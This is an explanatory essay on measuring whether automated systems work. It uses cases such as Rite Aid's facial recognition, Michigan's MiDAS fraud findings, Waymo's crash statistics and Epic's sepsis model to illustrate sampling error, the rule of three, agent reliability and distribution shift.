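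The FTC concludes that Rite Aid's facial recognition was especially likely to harm Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. Rite Aid had never measured error rates for any group, so the FTC had to rely on indirect evidence such as the confidence scores of alerts. Alerts with low scores were more likely to be false. Scores were significantly more likely to be low in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for entries with typically feminine names. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

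The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. If the company uses any other automated biometric surveillance, or returns to facial recognition after the ban, it must test the system before use and every year afterwards, under conditions that closely match real use. It must also have scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate. These requirements make something close to Robbins's claim about ignorance a legal duty for Rite Aid.

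Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally disagree[s]" with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC says that the company used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Calling it a pilot would not answer the FTC's main allegation, that Rite Aid did not measure how well the technology worked, because companies run pilots to find that out.

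### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Until August 2015, the software could take a case from suspicion to punishment without any human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit by five of the accused, sets out the steps:

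1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match.
2. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency.
3. If they did answer, certain multiple-choice responses also produced a finding of fraud, even from someone who said the false information was unintentional.
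4. The software sent out a notice, allowed 30 days for an appeal, and then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

One of the five, Patti Jo Cahoo, said she had not seen the questionnaire in her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. It had accused her of intentional deception, but according to the court, MiDAS had no programming to determine anyone's intentions. A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended.

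Many of the false findings came from spreading people's earnings evenly over time, which the same consultant had recommended for cases where better information was missing. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging those wages over the quarter gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

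Missing records caused other errors. The Detroit Free Press obtained documents suggesting that some files were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, according to its article republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Faxed forms went into a separate system that MiDAS could not read, so someone who had answered on time could appear not to have answered.

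Reported error rates in the case differ widely because the state carried out two reviews. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind the well-known 93% figure. The numbers for the wider review are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

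| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Wider review, August 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Wider review, August 2017: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Wider review, August 2017: total | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The first review covered only some of the cases that the computer had decided alone. The second added cases in which an investigator had taken part, and a smaller share of those findings was reversed. That explains most of the gap between the two reviews' reversal rates, but the rate for computer-only cases also fell, from 93% to 85%. If the second review included all the cases from the first, the computer-only cases it added must have had a reversal rate of about 74%.

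Applying the 93% to every case MiDAS handled is therefore a mistake. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* makes it when describing more than 60,000 fraud determinations "with a 93% error rate". That would mean about 56,000 false findings, roughly 12,000 more than the state reversed in its wider review.

These percentages are all shares of fraud findings, so they concern precision, and no review counted the frauds the computer missed. On the state's own figures, the computer's unaided findings had a precision of about 15%. The result also depends on which task the system is judged on. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS might have scored much better as a detector of overpayments, but the agency used it to accuse people of fraud and fine them.

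The table does not prove that investigators halved the error rate. They may have handled different kinds of cases, and the court noted that staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software. The human process also had a high reversal rate, at 44%.

Administrative judges were attributing false accusations to MiDAS by April 2014, yet the automatic findings continued for another 16 months. Few of the accused reached a judge. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while 62,784 went unappealed. According to Kohl, the agency sent notices to out-of-date addresses, so many people never received them and missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. An official could therefore have mistaken the low number of appeals for a sign that most findings were correct.

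The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Meanwhile, some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

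MiDAS followed "logic trees", rules that the agency supplied, instead of learning from examples as machine-learning systems do, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case still matters here because people can check whether a fraud finding is true in the same way whoever or whatever produced it. MiDAS also had the transparency that critics of opaque algorithms ask for. Reading its rules should have been enough to show that they could not establish intent, but somebody had to compare the findings with complete files to discover that records were missing.

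The agency may well have tested whether MiDAS followed its rules. Kohl reports that the vendor said the system was working as the state intended. Such a test would not show whether the people MiDAS accused were guilty.

### Does it work?

Critics often object that systems like these are biased, secretive or intrusive. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should first ask whether a system works, and that much of the debate about AI ethics takes for granted that it does. For example, researchers look for the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the system has some accuracy. Audits of hiring software focus on whether it selects people from protected groups at a high enough rate compared with others, and rarely cover whether it picks good employees, so a program that chose applicants at random would usually pass.

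Raji and colleagues say that people can weigh the costs and benefits of a product that works, but that one that doesn't work has no place on the market. Robbins takes the same view of mass surveillance, arguing that nobody can justify it if it doesn't work.

But few systems simply work or fail to work, and Raji and colleagues concede that functionality is hard to define. The skin cancer device DermaSensor, for example, raises many false alarms and may still be worth using. Whether a system works can also depend on whom it is used on, so testers can't always leave fairness until later. A facial recognition system might work for White men and fail for Black women. Even a system that works for everybody may be objectionable, and Bedoya sees a powerful argument that some decisions should not be automated at all.

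To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They then labelled the causes and grouped them into ten types, illustrating these with cases from the media and academic literature:

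| Group | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible link to the thing predicted | Inferring criminality from a face |
| Impossible tasks | Suitable data do not exist | Predicting crime from incomplete police records |
| Engineering | Poor design | Voice recognition that put catching cheats ahead of protecting the innocent |
| Engineering | Poor implementation | An Idaho disability benefits formula whose makers had discarded two-thirds of their records as faulty |
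| Engineering | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off with an accidental wave |
| After deployment | Fragility when conditions or wording change | A search engine that gave advice on what not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do |
| After deployment | Deliberate attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face detection |
| After deployment | Unplanned use | Las Vegas police running facial recognition searches on unsuitable photographs |
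| Communication | False or exaggerated claims | Accounting "AI" that was mostly human accountants |
| Communication | Selling a product for something it cannot reliably do | Amazon promoting facial recognition to police at lower match thresholds than it later said they needed |

MiDAS failed in several of these ways. Its rules could not detect intent, it could not read some records, and many people learned about the appeals process too late. Testing it against complete files could have exposed the first two problems before the agency accused anyone, but would probably have missed the third, which arose from how the notices reached people.

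The voice recognition case began in 2014, when the BBC programme *Panorama* found that international students in the UK were paying or persuading others to sit their English language exams.

Educational Testing Service, the company behind the exams, then used voice recognition to look for recordings in which someone else had taken the test for a student. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, the UK's immigration ministry, began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and did not initially ask an expert to do so.

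Experts later disagreed about how often the method was wrong, with estimates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those figures mean the share of "invalid" results that were mistaken, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations. The true number can't be worked out from the appeals, because a student might lose for lack of proof or win on grounds that had nothing to do with the recording. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those did so by disproving the allegation of cheating.

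### What can a collection of failures show?

People know about all these cases because something went wrong. An untested system that happened to work well would give the FTC no reason to sue and journalists little to write about. So even the 283 cases don't show how often untested systems fail, and 283 out of 800 is only the share of reports that met the researchers' criteria. To estimate a failure rate, somebody would have to list untested systems before knowing how they turned out, then measure each one. The rate could be lower than the headlines suggest, or higher, since harm that nobody notices never gets into a database.

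The cases are better evidence of how long an organisation can go on making mistakes. This matters because a manager might risk using an untested system on the assumption that somebody will notice if it fails and switch it off. In Michigan and at Rite Aid, the warnings came one at a time, as a judge's ruling or an employee's complaint about a false alert, and each could pass for an isolated error. The people best placed to object often lacked the information to do so. Rite Aid did not tell customers it was using facial recognition, and many people in Michigan did not know the agency had accused them.

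Ignorance was only part of the problem. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid soon learned of numerous false matches and kept using the system, and Michigan kept its automatic findings long after judges had begun to throw them out. A measured error rate would have been harder to dismiss than anecdotes, but it would have protected people only if someone had been willing to stop using the system because of it.

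## How much testing does it take to establish a success rate?

Any test covers only a sample of the cases a system will meet, so the measured success rate will usually differ a little from the true one. This lets a manager dismiss a poor result as bad luck, or a vendor present a lucky one as proof of quality. Statisticians can calculate how large the difference might plausibly be. A few hundred cases may be enough for a system that makes mistakes fairly often, but a system whose failures are rare and deadly can require more testing than anyone could do before release.

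### What a score leaves open

Suppose a mole classifier labels 90 of 100 test lesions correctly. Its true success rate could be 90%, but a classifier with a true rate of 87% or 93% could easily get the same score. The plausible true rates are those for which a score of 90 would not be surprising. If the true rate is p and the test has n cases, scores have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 95% Wilson confidence interval contains every value of p for which the actual score falls within that range. Here it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%.

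More cases make the interval narrower, but slowly:

| Correct labels | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases, so the number a hospital needs depends on what it has to decide. In the earlier example of system B, 100 cases were plenty because the hospital only had to tell a success rate of 99% from one of 81%. Telling 91% from 90% would take several thousand cases.

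Each rate depends on only some of the test cases. If a test includes 1,000 lesions and 200 are malignant, only those 200 count towards the sensitivity. A classifier that finds 190 of them has a measured sensitivity of 95%, with a confidence interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. Adding another 1,000 harmless moles would make the estimate of specificity more precise, but not the estimate of how many cancers the classifier misses.

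### Three hundred trials without a failure

A system that never fails in testing may still fail in use. Suppose it fails each trial independently with probability p. Then it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out any p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, then, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

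300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is under 1%. A system that failed exactly 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty, and would then make about 100 errors in its next 10,000 uses. If there is one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 475 trials to show the same thing. It would be cheating to discard the failed test and start again until 300 trials in a row were clean, because a system with a 1% failure rate would eventually produce such a run.

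### Hundreds of millions of miles

A 1% failure rate might be excellent for a mole classifier, but a car that killed someone on one mile in a hundred would be unacceptable. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

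Even that is a best case, since it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate itself, and to show that driverless cars were better than people:

| What the test is meant to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
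| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Tests based on injuries take far fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The second row requires so many miles for deaths because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths. The mileage in the last row gives a truly safer fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

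Larger improvements are easier to detect, but a stricter target requires more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to a car meant to have half the death rate of human drivers, then doubles the answer as a safety margin, giving 844 million miles without a death.

### Software that should almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

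A program fails less often as programmers remove bugs, and testers hoped to save time by extrapolating this trend to predict how reliable the program would become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

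Testing takes less time when software handles few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real life. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A mole classifier can label stored photographs much faster than patients arrive at a clinic. But testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and for a mole that may take a biopsy.

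Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the reliability people demand of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. These results concern extreme targets and don't justify skipping measurement altogether. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A classifier that misses 5% of cancers is far from the range that concerned Butler and Finelli, and a hospital can measure the classifier's error rate with a few hundred confirmed diagnoses.

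### Counting evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of a new car's safety. In practice, the car's engineers have simulations, design reviews, closed-track tests and perhaps years of experience with earlier models. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion but notes that it applies when accident-free miles are the only evidence of safety.

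Bayesian statistics can combine test miles with other evidence. The tester starts with a probability that the system is safe and updates it as results come in. An optimistic starting probability can therefore produce an optimistic conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger by having the tester state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

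Suppose engineers can justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly a tenth if they are right and just above the human rate if they are wrong. (A much higher rate would be worse for passengers, but testing would expose it sooner.) The odds that the engineers are right start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death raises those odds slightly, because such a mile is more likely if the car is the safer kind. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n(h − s)), where h is the human death rate per mile and s is a tenth of it. The probability reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 76 million miles without a death.

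| Starting confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the required mileage by nearly three-quarters from RAND's 275 million, although the 95% means something slightly different in each case. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the probability that this car is at least as safe as human drivers, while under the rule of three it means that the test would pass a car less safe than that at most 5% of the time.

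In the table, lowering the starting figure from 90% to 80% doubles the required mileage, and at 50% the prior evidence saves nothing. Engineers may find it hard to justify even 80%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do when expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable so often turn out to be wrong. A regulator who accepts prior evidence should therefore ask how often similar evidence has proved correct for earlier systems.

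### What Waymo's record establishes

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculations, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven about 200 times as far with nobody at the wheel. It could do so only by running a public taxi service, so it gathered this evidence after release.

According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is plausibly between about 79% and 85%, allowing for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

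The human benchmark is less certain than the arithmetic. Companies must report even minor crashes by driverless cars to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the 82% does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

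Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The two teams defined a crash differently but reached nearly the same figure for injuries, so Waymo's result is unlikely to depend on a convenient definition.

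IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars had driven. Other companies do not disclose their mileage, so IIHS could count 50 crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed under the rule of three, and one death would make the required distance much longer. The death rate on the city streets where Waymo operates may also differ from the national rate.

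Data on serious crashes give indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Many of the things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, so it would be surprising if these cars turned out to be deadlier than human drivers. But inferring the rate of one kind of failure from the rate of another could miss a fault that seldom hurts anyone but kills when it does.

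The 82% also doesn't apply to freeways. Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

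The ban and the 82% are compatible. A low crash rate on city streets is little evidence of how a car will behave at a closed freeway lane. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided in these incidents, so they would not have counted as failures even if its analysis had included freeways. A tester who counts only injuries can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Small groups and similar cases

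An overall rate can hide large differences. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The reduction is 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes. These differences matter to anyone deciding where to run the cars, but each figure comes from only a fraction of the data.

Striking results from small samples can be weak evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had none about 15% of the time. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) put the expected number at roughly 1.2 over 5.4 million miles, which made the evidence even weaker. Small samples can also make a system look bad. In Austin, where it had little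 data, IIHS found 4% more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's later figures for that city, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes, though the two analyses count different things.

A large medical test can still include too few patients from one group to establish a success rate for that group. Suppose a hospital tests a skin cancer classifier on 1,000 lesions, of which 50 come from patients with darker skin, and 10 of those 50 are malignant. If the classifier finds 9 of the 10, its measured sensitivity for this group is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The hospital cannot tell whether the classifier works well for these patients or misses four cancers in ten. Testing 1,000 more lesions chosen in the same way would add only about 10 cancers from this group, so it would be better to seek out patients with darker skin. The more groups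 a tester checks, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true rate. With separate 95% intervals for 20 unrelated groups, the chance is 64%.

The formulas so far also assume that trials are independent, but test cases often are not. Ten photographs from one patient share the same skin, camera and lighting, so a classifier that gets one wrong is likely to get others wrong. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. If cases come in groups of m and the correlation between results within a group is r, the effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by 1 + (m − 1)r.

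If a test uses 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 patients, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5, the photographs are equivalent to about 182 independent cases (1,000 divided by 5.5). A score of 90% would then have an interval from about 85% to 94%, instead of 88% to 92%. Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage of text or use many programming problems from one project. A developer who treats each question as independent will report error bars that are too narrow.

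### Updates restart the count

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. Kalra and Paddock's calculation works only if the car stays the same throughout the test miles. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the 271.3 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that these changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's record.

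Waymo replies that vehicle safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology, and even from different manufacturers' products. It adds that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data on each, and that it evaluates every new release before using it. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the whole fleet has affected road safety so far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. That is close to the latest figure, which is some evidence that the rate has been stable.

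But a passenger wants to know about the release that is driving the car today. Over 10 million miles, at the overall rates, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo about 7, so a release as bad as human drivers would soon be noticed. Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo has had about one such crash per 90 million miles, so a release with twice that rate would most likely have none in 10 million miles, and the increase would probably be missed. An update may also fail to fix the fault it was meant to correct. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones again after California had restricted their freeway driving in May 2026 over similar incidents and the company had made corrections.

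A developer can compare a new version of a system with the old one using fewer test cases if both versions run on the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 400 of 500 right and the new one gets 385. If the versions were tested on different cases, a gap of three percentage points could easily be luck. On the same cases, the developer can set aside those where both versions were right or both were wrong. If that leaves 45 cases, with the old version right on 30 and the new one on 15, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than one time in twenty, so the developer would have good reason to think that the update had made the system worse.

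### Success on one run, failure on the next

Butler and Finelli could assume that a program is either right or wrong about a given input, so the uncertainty came from not knowing which inputs would arrive. Language models add another kind of uncertainty because they usually choose their words partly at random, and may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. This matters particularly for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, because an unlucky choice early on can ruin the rest of the task.

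Imagine two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts. Agent A has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any task. Agent B always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks it completes at least once in five attempts | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks it completes in all five attempts | 33% | 80% |

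Developers call the second row pass@5, and some call the third pass^5. Which agent is better depends on how it will be used. A programmer who can check the result automatically is better off with A, since another attempt will usually fix a failure. An office that wants the same report every Monday and has nobody to check it is better off with B, once it has found out which tasks B can do. A vendor who quotes only the second row makes A look almost perfect, although A would fail to produce that office's report correctly about one week in five.

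Repeated runs cannot replace a wide range of tasks. Suppose a developer runs an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks and it succeeds in 800 of the 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the interval would run from about 77% to 82%. But for an agent like B, the repeats add no information about new tasks. The developer has learned only that it can do 40 of the 50 tasks, which gives an interval from 67% to 89%.

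Small error rates per step matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step job about 82% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time, if its errors were independent and it could not recover from them. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and sometimes one mistake leads to more, so testers have to measure success on whole jobs. A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices would do better to run it once from start to finish on each of 300 varied invoices than 30 times on each of ten.

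## Why can a system that did well in tests do worse in use?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for choosing them from a setting unlike the one where the system will be used. If a developer tests a mole classifier on 10,000 photographs from a specialist clinic, the interval around its score will be very narrow, yet the score may be a poor guide to how well the classifier works in a pharmacy. Researchers call a difference between the cases a system is tested on and those it is used on a distribution shift. The shift can come from a change in patients, but it can also occur with similar patients when the staff work differently or someone else does the typing.

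### A rarer disease

The classifier in the earlier example detects 95% of malignant lesions and clears 90% of harmless ones. A fifth of the lesions there were malignant, which is plausible in a clinic that sees only patients referred by a family doctor. Suppose a pharmacy chain buys the same classifier and offers it to anyone worried about a mole, so that only 2% of the lesions are malignant.

| Out of 10,000 lesions | 20% malignant | 2% malignant |
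|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 1,900 | 190 |
| Cancers missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 800 | 980 |
| Harmless lesions cleared | 7,200 | 8,820 |
| Precision | 70% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The classifier is exactly as good as before, but about five in six of the people it alarms now have nothing wrong with them. Accuracy hardly changes, so a pharmacist who watched only that figure would not notice the difference. The "harmless" label is wrong less often, about once in 883 times instead of once in 73.

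A buyer can predict this change in precision without running a new test, provided that the sensitivity s and specificity c stay the same and the buyer has a reasonable estimate of the local base rate b. The precision is then sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

Hospitals have the same problem with predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. It had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Because only 3.3% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, its precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. On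 a ward where a third of the patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 71%.

However, the base rate rarely changes without s or c changing too. In that study, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in patients under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). If the model's sensitivity and specificity had been the same for the older group as for the younger, its precision for the older group would have been about 77%. It was actually 13.7%, lower than the 22.9% for the younger group. The model correctly cleared 99.2% of the younger patients without sepsis but only 67.8% of the older ones, perhaps because older people in hospital are more likely to have abnormal test results for other reasons.

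### Different patients

Robbins's remark that skin cancer algorithms do poorly on darker skin has experimental support. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of biopsy-diagnosed lesions from patients with a range of skin tones and ran three existing classifiers on them. One, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 23% of those on the darkest. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap, which suggests that the classifiers had lacked examples of dark skin and that dark skin does not make the task impossible.

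Those classifiers are old, and the study gives no success rate for any product a hospital could buy today. Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs also did worse on dark skin.

The most relevant recent evidence on DERM comes from Earnshaw and colleagues, who measured a sensitivity of 95.3% in a department that did not use it on palms or soles. Melanomas in people with dark skin are more likely to occur there, so a limit that looks neutral excludes a larger share of their cancers. The 95.3% figure does not show how well DERM would detect melanomas on palms or soles.

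A system's performance can also vary between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning system, but results from hospitals with healthier patients would have overstated how well the model worked for them.

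Researchers usually summarise the performance of such models with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had performed well until other researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, where its AUROC was 0.60. After they refitted it to local data, the figure rose to 0.75. Refitting can evidently improve a model that performs poorly in a new place, but it requires local records of whether each patient bled heavily.

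### Clues that doctors leave in the record

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63 (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, 2026). According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations.

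Part of the gap came from how Epic defined the start of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the developers dated it to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. They had therefore built a model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which doctors sometimes fail to do.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, investigated how much the model's success depended on doctors' suspicions. They measured its performance in three ways on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The first measurement counted every score up to the day the patient went home. The second left out scores from after the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third also left out scores from after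 a doctor had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
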